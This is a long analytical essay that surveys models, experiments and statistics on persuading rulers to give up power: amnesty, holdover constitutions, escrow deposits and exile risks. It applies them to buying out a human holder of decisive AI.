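A buyer who wants him to leave without any wrongdoing has to make leaving worth as much to him as staying. This takes an offer worth 4 in the first term, 8 in the second, 12 in the third and 16 in the fourth. Most of the increase comes from lost safety, so a believable amnesty could supply 12 of the 16 without any money.

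For some payoffs, a leader who planned his whole career at the start would do no wrong and leave office after one term. A promise of amnesty might change this by removing the threat of prosecution that restrained him. A short-sighted leader ignores that threat at first, so it doesn't deter him, but it later makes him harder to remove. The case for promising amnesty in advance is therefore stronger if holders of AI are likely to drift into illegality one step at a time than if they are likely to plan a seizure of power carefully.

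The trap may not require short-sightedness. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2016), in *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, argue that even a rational ruler can get stuck in repression he later regrets, if past wrongdoing makes further repression more useful to him. They also point to rulers who improved, such as Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, so Basu goes too far in calling the decline inexorable.

Basu also has doubts about buying tyrants out. In the text that The Wire reprinted, he imagines the United States offering Kim Jong-un protection and a castle on a Pacific island. He thinks the offer might work once, but as a regular policy it would lead people with no interest in power to try to become tyrants just to get the castle. He prefers agreements made in advance, such as an international limit on terms in office, which would stop the escalation early. Someone would still have to enforce the limit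 against a leader who ignored it.

### Supporters who can depose their leader

In Myerson's model, a court of supporters makes at least some of a ruler's promises believable. The ruler of an island collects an income R and faces challengers who arrive at random. Captains fight for him in return for a yearly wage as long as he stays in power.

Suppose R is 100 a year, the ruler discounts the future at 10% a year, and a challenger arrives about once a decade. Each side has 12 captains, so each has an even chance of winning a battle. When forces are unequal, Myerson's formula gives the larger side a chance of winning somewhat greater than its share of the captains; the exponent here is 1.5. If a battle costs each captain 5, he needs a wage of 2 a year to make fighting worthwhile.

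A ruler who pays all 12 captains has a position with an expected value of about 507. If he cheats one captain and the others never find out, he saves 2 a year but fights the next battle with 11 captains, and the expected value rises slightly to about 509. The captains can work this out, so they don't believe he will keep all 12, and he cannot recruit that many.

Now suppose the captains meet regularly at court, and all of them will desert if he cheats any one of them. If he cheated, he would keep the full income until the next challenger arrived and get nothing after that, which is worth 500. Paying all 12 is worth 507, so he pays them. The meetings let him raise an army that he otherwise could not. Myerson calls the standards that the captains enforce a personal constitution, on which formal constitutions may depend.

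The court works only if the captains learn when the ruler cheats one of them and he would lose power without them. A holder of decisive AI may need no captains. He could imitate the court only by making the system depend on the cooperation of several people, in a way he cannot undo. Those people would also have to care whether he kept his promise to the public.

If a ruler sells his island and keeps the money, he cheats all his captains, which gives them a reason to overthrow him before the sale is complete. A buyer might therefore have to pay an AI holder's senior staff and backers as well as the holder.

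### Keeping an income that the new government cannot take

A departing ruler might instead write the constitution under which his successors govern. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, find that outgoing dictators who impose one are less likely to be severely punished. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, argue that a constitution alone does not protect the old rulers, even if it gives them a veto, because an elected government can call it illegitimate and ignore it.

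An ex-ruler's threat to take power back protects only part of the payment promised for leaving. Suppose a military government gets 40 a year from ruling. The opposition offers it 60 to leave, which it could afford because democracy would bring in foreign aid and investment. Once the generals have left, a coup is risky and worth only 25 to them, so the new government can cut the payment to just above 25 without provoking one. The generals expect this and refuse to leave, since they would end up with less than the 40 they get now. Larger foreign aid would not persuade them, because the new government would keep the increase.

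In Fearon and Francois's model, the solution is for the old rulers to keep direct control of some sources of income. If the generals hold mines that bring in 50 a year, and seizing the mines would mean a war that costs the government more than the mines are worth, the government leaves the mines alone. The generals now get 50 for leaving power and 40 for staying. The government would have to start a fight to take this income, whereas with a promised payment the generals would have had to start one to recover what the government withheld.

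Myanmar's generals left office on roughly these terms. Their 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military, enough to block any amendment, and barred the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from the presidency. After her party won the 2015 election, it created a post above the president for her. The generals signalled that a coup was possible, then accepted the change.

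The military's income was better protected than its constitution. The military controlled the ministry that ran local administration, and military families and their friends owned many of the businesses that foreign investors needed as partners. It also dominated the jade-producing areas. Fearon and Francois cite an estimate by the campaign group Global Witness that jade production was worth $31 billion in 2014, about half of the country's official GDP, though they allow that the figure may be too high. The elected government largely left these sources of income alone.

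The arrangement lasted about five years. Suu Kyi's party won by an even larger margin in November 2020, and on 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, the military arrested her and took back control. A civil war followed. In the model, the old rulers' ability to stage a coup weakens over time, and a clear sign that democracy is about to become secure can lead them to stage one while they still can. Myanmar fits this account but is not an independent test of it, because Fearon and Francois use the case to illustrate the theory. It does show that the seller can break such a bargain even when the buyer has mostly left the seller's income alone.

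For this protection to work, the former ruler must hold something that produces income and that the new government would find very hard to seize. A buyer that had just received decisive AI could probably seize almost anything easily. If the former holder kept enough AI to prevent that, he would have what successors fear in Debs's model, and he could use it to return to power as the generals did. The arrangement seems more workable before anyone has decisive AI. A developer could then give up control of its most dangerous systems and keep ordinary businesses in several countries, which no single government could easily take.

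## Laboratory experiments on giving up power

The models above mostly assume that a ruler will sell his power once selling it pays more than keeping it. Economists have tested this assumption in experiments where one student has a little power over another's money and the other can offer to buy that power. The stakes are only a few dollars, but experimenters can change whether promises are binding while keeping everything else the same, which historians can't do.

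### A game about the power to tax

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, turned Acemoglu's model into a game that takes a few minutes to play. They ran it with 160 students at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina between August and November 2012. A computer assigned half of the students to be rulers and half to be citizens. The students saw only the labels "player 1" and "player 2", and nobody told them the game was about politics. Each student kept the same role for two practice rounds and four paid ones, alternating between two anonymous partners.

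The citizen chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1 and earns 0.5 + 2e points. He also gets leisure worth (1 − e²)/2 points, which the ruler can't tax. The two players have 1 point between them if he does no work and 2.5 if he works as hard as he can. Each point was worth $5.18.

Each round, the citizen offers the ruler a payment in return for the power to tax. The ruler either accepts the offer or refuses it and announces a tax. The citizen then works. At the end, either the computer enforces the promised payment or tax, or the player who promised it picks a new amount, up to the citizen's whole income. The four groups differ only in whose promises the computer enforces.

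| Promise the computer enforced | Rulers who sold: predicted | Rulers who sold: actual | Total points: predicted | Total points: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Ruler's tax promise, with a 25% chance | 0% | 3.7% | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| Ruler's tax promise, with a 75% chance | 0% | 2.5% | 2.50 | 1.96 |
| Citizen's payment, always | 100% | 51% | 2.50 | 2.01 |

Rulers made 80 decisions in each group. They sold 13 times out of 240 in the three groups where the citizen could go back on his offer, and 41 times out of 80 in the group where he could not. Because the computer assigned students to groups at random, this is good evidence that enforcement caused the extra sales.

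The few rulers who sold power on trust mostly did badly. In the group with no enforcement, eight sellers had offers averaging 1.62 points and received an average of 0.59. In the two groups where only the ruler's promise was binding, there were five sales, and the averages and spreads that Galiani and colleagues report imply that four of the sellers got nothing. Real people therefore behaved only slightly better than the citizens in Acemoglu's model, who stop paying as soon as they have power. Galiani and colleagues attribute the voluntary payments to altruism, or to gratitude towards a ruler who had taken a risk.

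As in Acemoglu's model, a ruler who stayed could raise the total nearly as much as one who sold. Compared with no enforcement, a tax promise that held three times in four raised the total by 0.44 points and an enforceable sale raised it by 0.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Citizens did better when they could buy the ruler out, averaging 0.90 points compared with 0.72 when he only promised restraint.

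### Weak promises

A tax promise with a 25% chance of holding raised the total by only 0.02 points, when the theory predicted almost 0.9. Extra work always reduces the citizen's leisure but earns him money only if the promise holds, so in theory his best effort is twice the chance that it will hold. That means an effort of 0.5 when the chance is 25%, and full effort when it is 50% or more. The citizens in this group chose 0.34 on average, about the same as citizens with no promise.

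Galiani and colleagues take this as a warning about gradual reform, since several small gains in credibility might each have no effect. But the students may simply not have understood what a weak promise was worth. Before playing, they took a five-question quiz on the rules. One question asked how hard a citizen should work under a tax promise with a one-in-four chance of binding, and only about 27% answered it correctly, compared with 78% or more on each of the others. People who can't work out the value of a weak promise will probably ignore it, whereas a company with lawyers and a finance department would presumably do the calculation.

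The result also concerns the ruler's promise, whereas a buyout depends on the citizen's promise to pay. The computer made the ruler's promise binding only some of the time, but it enforced the citizen's payment either always or never. The experiment therefore did not test whether a ruler would sell power for a modest chance of being paid, as in the earlier numerical example.

### Why half the rulers still refused

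The 39 refusals in the group where payment was certain are puzzling, but low offers explain a good part of them. The rulers who refused had been offered an average of 0.74 points (about $3.80) and earned 1.02 (about $5.30) by keeping power, so refusing was on average the better choice for them. Those who sold received 1.19 points.

The theory had predicted that 0.5 points would be enough to buy out a ruler. A citizen who expects to lose everything should do no work, which leaves the ruler with only the 0.5 points that the citizen earns without effort. In the experiment, however, citizens who had just failed to buy out their ruler chose an average effort of 0.32, and the ruler took about 90% of what they earned. Their work made staying in power more valuable to the ruler, which raised the price of a buyout.

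The citizens whose offers failed could have gained by offering more. A sale with full effort creates 2.5 points, and they ended up with 0.49, so any payment below about 2 would have left them better off. But the rules gave a ruler who wanted 1.1 no way to ask for it. Galiani and colleagues describe earlier experiments, by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer and by Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee, in which pairs could bargain and sign a binding agreement. Those pairs tended to reach the efficient outcome. Real negotiations over a buyout would also involve counter-offers, so a deal with guaranteed payment might succeed more than 51% of the time.

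Galiani and colleagues suggest that rulers may also have refused out of annoyance. In the *ultimatum game*, a standard experiment, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject offers that they consider insulting. Rulers could easily have done the same, because a ruler who turned down a low offer lost little or nothing while the citizen lost a great deal.

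Confusion looks less likely. The rulers who refused scored slightly higher on the quiz than those who sold, 11.8 against 10.8. The share of sales also showed no trend over the four paid rounds, whereas it might have risen if rulers had been learning that they should sell. But the quiz had no questions about the sale itself, so a student could have done well without knowing what an offer was worth.

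The remaining explanation is attachment to control, which the data can't confirm or rule out. A ruler who refuses 0.74 points might be calculating correctly, punishing a stingy partner, or unwilling to give up power at any reasonable price. Only offers clearly above 1.02 could distinguish these motives, because a calculating ruler should accept them and an attached one might not. The refused offers varied a good deal around their average, so some may have been that high, but the averages don't show how often this happened or why. The 80 decisions also came from only 20 students, so a few stubborn ones could have changed the total considerably.

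People also tend to demand more for something they already have than they would pay to get it, which is called the *endowment effect*. According to *Experimenting with the Coase theorem*, a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ended a run of successful tests of the theorem because this effect made people reluctant to trade. A computer had given the Argentine rulers their power only minutes earlier. If even they felt some reluctance to give it up, a founder who had spent 15 years building a company would probably feel much more.

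### Putting a price on control

To measure attachment to control, an experimenter has to separate it from the practical reasons for keeping control. People may keep the right to make a decision because they think they will make it better than anyone else, or because they like making it themselves. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to measure the second motive alone, in money.

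One experiment paired students in Zurich as principals and agents. The principal starts with the right to run a risky project and can hand it to her agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions, which may favour different players, and pays points for a chance of success. In the games with lower costs, a 50% chance costs 25 points and a 40% chance costs 16. The principal also names the lowest chance of success at which she would rather let the agent run the project. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping control and handing it over.

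Suppose she would buy a 50% chance herself and names 40% as her minimum for the agent. In one of the games, keeping control then gives her an even chance of 195 or 75 points. Handing over control at her minimum gives her a 40% chance of 190 points, and 100 points otherwise. Later in the session, the experimenters show her both gambles in a shuffled list, without telling her where they came from, and ask for the smallest certain payment she would take in place of each. Suppose she answers 120 points for the first and 140 for the second. She had treated the two as equal when the first came with control, so control must have been worth 20 points to her, about 17% of the first gamble's value.

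The average premium among the 69 principals was 16.7%, and 83% of them had a positive one. Bartling and colleagues checked several other explanations. The premium was unrelated to how strongly people disliked losses, for instance, and it did not seem to come from a belief that personal involvement brings luck, because 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves. The size of the premium is less certain, because the gap was only 7.1% when they compared the average payoffs of the two gambles instead of asking for prices.

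If the Argentine rulers had the same 17% premium, they would have wanted about 1.19 points to give up a position worth 1.02. The citizens could easily have paid that. In the earlier numerical example, the pleasure of ruling prevented the sale only when it was worth more than 0.3 per period to a ruler whose income was 0.1. A 17% premium on that income is less than 0.02. So a liking for control as strong as these students showed would make a buyout somewhat more expensive but would not prevent it.

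Bartling and colleagues found that people placed a larger premium on control when the two players wanted similar things than when their interests clashed. They had expected the opposite, since control amounts to power over somebody when interests clash. They suggest that people enjoy a decision more when it also benefits someone else. If that holds outside the laboratory, a holder of decisive AI who believed that the public shared his aims might be harder to buy out than one who did not.

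### Self-reliance or domination

People may like control because they enjoy ruling others or because they want to carry out their own plans. Adam Smith thought that slavery would never end in a democracy of slave owners because they loved to dominate. The Zurich experiment could not separate the two motives, so Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated it in France and Japan with three kinds of agent to tell them apart.

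In the first version, the agent was a person, as in Zurich. In the second, it was a computer program, so neither choice gave one person power over another. In the third, a program made the agent's decisions but a passive person received the agent's payoffs. Any premium in the second version must come from *self-reliance*, the wish to carry out one's own decision. Any increase in the premium from the second version to the third measures the desire for power over another person, and any further increase from the third to the first measures the wish for *independence* from somebody else's choices.

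| Motive | France, in points | Japan, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power over another person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence from another person | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Self-reliance was the only positive motive that Ferreira and colleagues could distinguish from chance in either country. They found weak evidence that the 132 Japanese principals slightly disliked having power over someone, and no evidence that the 142 French principals liked or disliked it. They mention a rather different experiment, by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel, that also found no taste for power but found a wish for independence.

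The result doesn't show that rulers are indifferent to ruling. Participants could only change an anonymous stranger's payment by a few euros, unseen and without thanks, whereas a head of state gets plenty of status and recognition. People may value power for these, so Ferreira and colleagues themselves warn against reading the result as proof that power is not a motive.

The finding on self-reliance is more useful. Someone who mainly wants to carry out his own plans might give up government if he could still run something else large, such as a laboratory or a space programme. Offering him that would cost a buyer less than satisfying a wish to dominate. This would not work if his plans were for the AI itself. The students also paid to keep control from a computer program, so handing the AI to a neutral, automated custodian would not necessarily make it easier to give up.

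### When the holder is a group

Companies and governments make decisions through groups, which often act less emotionally than individuals in experiments. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the Zurich experiment with 210 participants in Cologne. Some decided alone and others in pairs who had to agree. The premium was 17.0% for individuals, very close to the original result, and 17.6% for pairs.

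The premium varied widely among pairs. In 21 of the 30 pairs, both members were content with how they had reached their decisions, and the premium was only 8.6%. In the other nine, at least one member had felt excluded or had given up arguing, and the premium was 38.7%. Nine pairs is a small sample, and Buffat and colleagues sorted the pairs using a questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards, so conflict may not have caused the higher premium. Perhaps people who badly want control are also harder to work with. Still, a buyer dealing with a divided board might reasonably expect a higher price or no answer.

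### Deposits that cost enough to lose

In Argentina, promises became reliable because the experimenters' computer enforced them. Another method is to have the promiser put down money that he loses if he breaks his promise. *Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007) tested this with escrow. An investor decides whether to hand over money, which then grows, and an *allocator* either splits the proceeds or keeps them all. A selfish allocator would keep everything, so a wary investor hands over nothing. Before the investor decides, the allocator can place a deposit in escrow, which he forfeits if he keeps everything.

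Suppose, as a made-up example, that the investment grows to 30 and the allocator can take half or cheat and take it all, gaining an extra 15. If cheating loses him a deposit of 5, he still comes out 10 ahead, so the deposit shouldn't reassure the investor. With a deposit of 16, he would lose 1 by cheating. Bracht and Feltovich compared games with no escrow, games that allowed only deposits too small to deter cheating in theory, and games that also allowed one large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

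When allocators chose the large deposit, investors invested and allocators shared. Galiani and colleagues, reviewing the experiment, conclude that only a high deposit made the allocator's promise credible. Bracht and Feltovich still found substantial investment without the large deposit, but it was well below the level with it and declined as the game went on. Goodwill alone is therefore a poor basis for a pension meant to last for decades, since it wore off here within an afternoon.

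In a buyout, the former holder of decisive AI may be unable to make a large enough deposit. A deposit has to exceed what its owner could gain by cheating, and taking back the AI might be worth more than anything he could deposit. A buyer who withholds a pension gains at most the pension, and somebody could place that amount in escrow.

### Students, rulers and the computer that enforces the rules

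The small stakes are less of a problem for some of these results than for others. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the premium for control roughly doubled too, so it behaved like a percentage rather than a fixed amount. This is encouraging, because if it holds at much larger stakes, a buyer who can offer a fortune could also afford to add 17%. But both sets of payoffs were small. Someone with several billion dollars may get almost nothing from another billion, while still valuing control of a country as much as before. The money needed to compensate him for losing control could then grow far beyond any fixed percentage.

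A bigger difficulty is that the subjects were students. The computer gave them power at random, which makes the comparisons between groups trustworthy, but rulers and chief executives don't get their positions that way. Most of them wanted power, worked for it for years and beat other people who wanted it too. The Zurich premiums varied widely between students, and about one student in six had a negative premium. If the people with the highest premiums are the most likely to pursue power, the average student is a poor guide to whoever ends up controlling decisive AI. However, executives have experience and advisers, so they are less likely than students to misunderstand a contract or lose a good deal by making a careless opening offer.

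The enforcer is the least realistic part of the Argentine game, because neither player could disobey the computer, bribe it or switch it off. A court could enforce an early sale in a similar way, but once someone has decisive AI, the group with no enforcement is probably the closer match. In that group, rulers kept their power nine times out of ten. Even there, citizens faced less risk than a real buyer would. A ruler who sold lost the power to tax for the rest of the round, so the citizen never had to worry that he would take the money and then retake power.

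## Statistics on what happens to departing rulers

Some rulers have been jailed, exiled or killed after leaving office, while a student who sold power in the Argentine experiment could lose a few dollars at most. Political scientists have counted how often this happened to rulers, which gives a rough idea of how much protection a seller would need and whether a written guarantee can provide it.

### How dangerous it is to leave

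A ruler's fate after losing office depends heavily on how he loses it. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) compared leaders who lost office under their country's own rules, for example at an election, with leaders removed by force, usually in a coup. About 8% of those who left under the rules then suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those removed by force. Goemans, like Debs, explains this by the new ruler's fear that the old one will come back.

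A buyout would be an orderly exit, but 8% probably underestimates the seller's risk. Goemans's data include the presidents and prime ministers of stable democracies, who rarely have much to fear. Leaders who expect punishment also tend to stay in power, so orderly exits happen mostly when leaving is safe. Dictators fare much worse. In *Accountable for what?*, Escribà-Folch (2013) found that 47% of those who ruled between 1946 and 2004 went to jail, went into exile or died as a consequence of losing power.

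In a 2008 article in the *Revista Mexicana de Sociología*, Escribà-Folch found that personalist dictators, who rule without a party or army strong enough to constrain them, were more likely to be punished after leaving power than other dictators, and that military and one-party rulers were much less likely to be. The evidence on military rulers is mixed, since Debs found that autocratic successors killed them more often than they killed other dictators. Personalist dictators plausibly fare worse because a party or an officer corps outlives its leader and can go on protecting him, while an organisation built around one man tends to collapse when he leaves. A founder who controlled decisive AI alone might lack protection for the same reason.

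A separate article by Escribà-Folch (2008) identifies the strength of the opposition and the international context as the two main influences on a dictator's fate. The Mexican article reports that punishment was more likely in regions with many dictatorships and less likely when more of the world was democratic. This seemingly backwards result fits Debs's figures, since new democracies often had strategic reasons to leave former dictators alone.

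Fear of what will happen after they lose power also changes how rulers behave in office. Goemans argues that a leader who expects a coup has a reason to start a war, because he can send potential plotters to the front. One of his examples is Idi Amin's 1978 invasion of Tanzania. Amin's soldiers were pursuing mutineers from his own army, and contemporaries thought the invasion was mainly a way to deal with the army. A believable guarantee of safety may therefore benefit the public even before the ruler leaves, since he has less need to take risks such as starting a war.

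### Constitutions that outlast the dictatorship

Albertus and Menaldo provide the most direct test of whether a written guarantee helps. For 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004, they recorded whether the new democracy kept a *holdover constitution*, meaning one written under the dictatorship, and whether the last ruler before the transition suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office.

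| Constitution of the new democracy | Last rulers | Punished within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdover | 54 | 5 | 9% |
| Other | 59 | 14 | 24% |
| All | 113 | 19 | 17% |

None of the 54 rulers with a holdover constitution was put to death. Albertus and Menaldo report the two rates as 4% and 12% because they divide both counts by all 113 transitions. The rates within each group, 9% and 24%, are the relevant ones for a departing ruler. If constitutions made no difference, a gap this wide would still occur by chance about one time in twenty.

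In their statistical models, the reduction in risk is 15 percentage points when the constitution is the only factor, and 19 points after controlling for the country's wealth, growth and population, civil war, and the ruler's record in international conflicts. The result also holds when they control for the ruler's age, how he took power and how long he held it. They then widened the sample to everyone who had held power in the year before the transition. Of those 145 rulers, 34 were punished, only eight of them under a holdover constitution.

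This agreement is less reassuring than the number of models suggests, because the models all rely on much the same few punishments. The study also defines "dictator" very broadly. It includes William Gladstone, who was prime minister of Britain before the country met the study's standard for democracy. It counts Michael Collins as a ruler punished by death, although he died in an ambush during Ireland's civil war. The holdover group includes the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and Sweden around 1900, where nobody was likely to jail an outgoing prime minister. Removing these four cases only raises the rate under holdover constitutions from 9% to 10%.

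A holdover constitution also differs somewhat from an exit guarantee. The dictatorship may have written it decades earlier for other reasons, and the last ruler may have had no part in it. The data are therefore better evidence about the value of keeping old rules than about the value of a bargain made when a ruler leaves.

### The strong ruler problem

The constitution itself may not protect anyone, because a dictator strong enough to impose one may also be strong enough to avoid prison without it. Albertus and Menaldo try to address this with instrumental variables, a method that isolates the variation in constitutions due to some outside factor. That factor must affect whether a country keeps the old constitution, but must not affect the ruler's fate in any other way.

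They use two such factors. The first is how long the country has had an organised state, on the theory that a dictator needs working institutions to draft and enforce a constitution. The second is whether the dictatorship had an effective legislature, which would make it easier to run a constitutional assembly. They estimate that moving from the youngest states to the oldest raises the chance of a holdover constitution by 65 percentage points, and that an effective legislature raises it by 21 points.

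An old, well-organised state might protect a former ruler from revenge simply because its courts and police function, and an effective legislature might contain friends who protect him whatever the constitution says. Albertus and Menaldo answer that a ruler's strength and a holdover constitution do not always go together. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Hastings Banda of Malawi were powerful, left no holdover constitution and were punished, while B. J. Habibie of Indonesia was weak, left one and was not punished. These cases show that a ruler's strength alone doesn't determine whether he is punished, but they don't rule out protection by a well-organised state or an effective legislature.

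The formal test finds no sign of a problem, but it checks whether the two factors give conflicting answers, so it would probably miss a problem if both were misleading in the same direction. The factors may also predict holdover constitutions too weakly to be useful. In the main version of the analysis, neither is a significant predictor at the usual 5% level once the other variables are included.

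The linear estimates correspond to a fall in punishment of between 91 and 144 percentage points, even though the rate without a holdover constitution was only 24%. Albertus and Menaldo caution against reading these numbers as probabilities, but such extreme values suggest that the method can't measure the size of the effect. They are confident that the relationship is causal. It is safer to conclude that rulers with holdover constitutions fared considerably better, and that the constitution was probably part of the reason.

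### What the old rulers keep

A clause that forbids prosecution offers little protection if the next parliament can delete it. The constitutions that Albertus and Menaldo describe give the old elite seats in the new institutions, vetoes over their decisions, or continued influence over the army, so that the elite can defend the clause.

In South Africa, for example, the National Party, which had governed under apartheid, agreed to elections that it knew the African National Congress would probably win. In return, the 1993 constitution made the party part of a Government of National Unity from 1994 to 1999, whose cabinet was supposed to decide by consensus. The constitution also gave minority groups a veto over local policies that affected them, and protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement when the new government took office. Provinces could write their own constitutions,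 and those that the old elite still ran, such as the Western Cape, could obstruct redistribution by the national government.

During the election campaign, Nelson Mandela told crowds not to expect their lives to change dramatically afterward. Albertus and Menaldo quote Neville Alexander's later assessment that control of the economy, the judiciary, the security forces and the upper civil service had stayed substantially in the same hands. The old rulers had given up the right to govern alone but kept positions from which they could resist a government they disliked.

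The 113 transitions don't include South Africa, probably because the study's definition of democracy requires power to pass between parties, and the ANC won every national election in the period. South Africa is therefore an example of the mechanism but not part of the statistical evidence.

Bulgaria, one of the countries in the data, provides an example of the mechanism. Prosecutors charged Andrey Lukanov, the last communist leader, with corruption after the transition. His party held only 44% of the seats in parliament, but this was enough to get the charges dropped. Albertus and Menaldo also looked for the mechanism across democracies since the Second World War. Those with holdover constitutions had militaries about a third larger and were 22 percentage points more likely to use proportional representation, which helps small parties win seats. They were also 15 points more likely to have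 a right-wing executive and 34 points less likely to let people elect both their mayor and their local council directly. These comparisons support the idea that the old elite keeps influence, but they don't test whether that influence kept former rulers out of prison.

The guarantee lets the ruler keep part of the power he is supposed to be selling. If the former holder of decisive AI kept a veto over how its new owners used the system, he would be safer, but the public would get less control than it paid for.

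### Can anyone enforce the pact?

The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued in 1999 that pacts and constitutions explain few transitions to democracy, because nobody can enforce them once the transition is over. Acemoglu described the same commitment problem.

Albertus and Menaldo reply that a new democracy has several reasons to keep a constitution it dislikes. Changing it requires a broad coalition, which is slow and difficult to build. The text also shows officers and other members of the old elite which terms to defend together, so each knows when the others will act. A government that ignores the clauses it dislikes teaches people that they can ignore laws too. The old elite can also use its early advantages to gain more, by redrawing electoral districts or paying for parties and newspapers.

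Geddes's point still largely holds under this reply, because the promise alone is unenforceable and the former rulers enforce it with the power they have kept. The reply is still a useful answer to her pessimism about dictators, because their officers and allies usually remain in place after they go. It is less useful against a government with decisive AI, which might not need to fear those officers and allies. If such a government cared about acting legally, the difficulty of changing the text might still slow it down for a while.

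Even for dictators, the arrangement often isn't available. Albertus and Menaldo point out that ruling is lucrative, so a dictator may prefer to stay another year if leaving later will be no more dangerous. A caretaker government may tear up the pact, or officers who fear for themselves may stage a coup and punish the ruler for negotiating. The first steps towards a transition can also encourage the opposition to demand better terms than he will accept. A few rulers suffer despite a holdover constitution. Serbia kept its old constitution after Slobodan Milošević lost power in 2000, but he was in prison within a year.

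### After the first year

Albertus and Menaldo count only punishment within a year of a ruler leaving office, because they wanted to exclude punishment for things he did afterwards. This is sensible for their question, but a ruler who sells power at 60 also wants to be safe at 80, and the one-year limit may make the guarantee look more durable than it is.

They code both Augusto Pinochet of Chile and Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea as unpunished. Pinochet left the presidency in 1990 under a constitution written by his own regime, which reserved places for its allies as senators for life. British police arrested him in 1998. Chun left office in 1988, and a South Korean court sentenced him to death in 1996. A higher court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, and he was pardoned in 1997 after about two years in custody.

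Counting these two men as punished would raise the rate under holdover constitutions from 9% to 13%. Comparing that figure with the other group's current rate would be unfair, because some rulers in that group must also have been punished later. A longer window could narrow or widen the gap between the groups. It would probably narrow if the old elite's vetoes expire and its generals retire, because its protection weakens while the crimes stay on record.

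Albertus and Menaldo found that former dictators lived significantly longer after leaving office in democracies with holdover constitutions. Those who had died by the end of the data had survived for 16 years on average, so the one-year measure covers only a small part of a typical retirement. But length of life is a crude measure of safety, because a former dictator can live a long time in prison or exile. Leaving out those who were still alive may also distort the comparison.

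### Courts in other countries

Pinochet's constitution bound only Chile, so it did not stop British police from arresting him. Any domestic guarantee leaves a ruler similarly exposed to prosecution abroad. Exile used to let rulers escape domestic enemies, and wealthy hosts could make it comfortable, but international prosecution has made it riskier for rulers who committed serious crimes.

Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, measured the change by comparing leaders who had presided over mass atrocities, whom he calls culpable, with those who had not. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at nearly the same rate. Since then, culpable leaders have been about six times less likely to do so. He chose 1998 because Pinochet was arrested that year and states agreed to create the International Criminal Court.

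The comparison between leaders makes this persuasive. If exile had become less common in general, or if hosts had become less generous to all leaders, those without atrocities on their record should have stopped using it too. Something else might still have changed for culpable leaders in particular. For example, the Cold War had ended a few years earlier, and great powers may have lost interest in sheltering brutal allies. The estimate also presumably rests on a small number of culpable leaders who fled, so the factor of six is less certain than the direction of the change.

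*Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric, 2018), a summary for a general audience, names Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire and Bashar al-Assad of Syria as leaders who clung to power instead of retiring abroad. But Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024, when rebels were about to take Damascus. This suggests that a culpable leader will still go into exile if the host is powerful enough to ignore foreign courts and the alternative is capture.

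Civil wars last longer when culpable leaders cannot safely go into exile. Krcmaric (2015), in *The Justice Dilemma*, finds that since 1998 civil conflicts have lasted significantly longer when a culpable leader was in power, whereas before that year culpability made no detectable difference. But he also finds that leaders have been about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities than they were before 1998, because such crimes would now rule out exile.

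The evidence for deterrence is weaker than the evidence on exile because it compares two periods, and much else in world politics changed between them. But the two effects are consistent with each other and with the trade-off in Larcom and colleagues' model.

A holder of decisive AI who had broken no serious law would lose little from this change, and would have a reason to sell before breaking one. A holder who had already used the system to attack people would need protection from every country able to try him, which a single government can't promise. Albertus and Menaldo expected domestic constitutions to remain useful despite the International Criminal Court, partly because the UN Security Council must approve the prosecution of leaders in countries that haven't joined the court. A great power's veto may shield a former ruler, but only while that power is willing to use it.

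### Loans to the next government

Statistics on direct payments to departing rulers are scarce because the terms are rarely published. The closest evidence concerns money that arrives after they have gone. *The Golden Hello and Political Transitions* (Aidt, Albornoz and Gassebner, 2017) covers 123 developing countries between 1970 and 2002. It defines a *golden hello* as a new low-interest loan programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank within two years of a change of regime. New democracies received 61 of these, and new autocracies received 24.

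The money goes to the successors, so in the theory it influences the old elite indirectly. A rich minority rules, and a poor majority sometimes has the chance to revolt and take everything. If the poor expect a loan to follow democratization, they are more likely to accept the vote instead of revolting. The elite then gives up power to avoid a revolt. But the loans also give the elite a reason to retake power. After a coup, the new autocracy may receive a loan, and if another revolt later forces the elite to restore democracy, it can share in the loan that follows.

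Suppose, as a made-up example, that the elite gets 10 a year when it rules and 6 under democracy, values next year's income at 90% of this year's, and has a good opportunity to stage a coup one year in five. In the model, a coup is then worth about 14.3 to the elite, so it won't stage one that costs 15. If the elite also expects to gain 2 from the loans that follow each change of regime, a coup is worth about 17.6, and the elite stages one. If lenders pay only new democracies, a coup is worth about 15.6, which is still more than it costs. The value returns to 14.3 only if the elite gets no share of the loans.

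To test the theory, Aidt and colleagues needed a measure of what people in each country expected. They assumed that expectations followed past practice, so they counted the golden hellos that other countries in the same region had already received. Each additional one raised the odds of a transition to democracy by 3.8%. This is a small effect, because the chance of a transition in a given year was only about 2%. One more golden hello in the region would raise that to about 2.1%, and eight more would raise it to about 2.7%.

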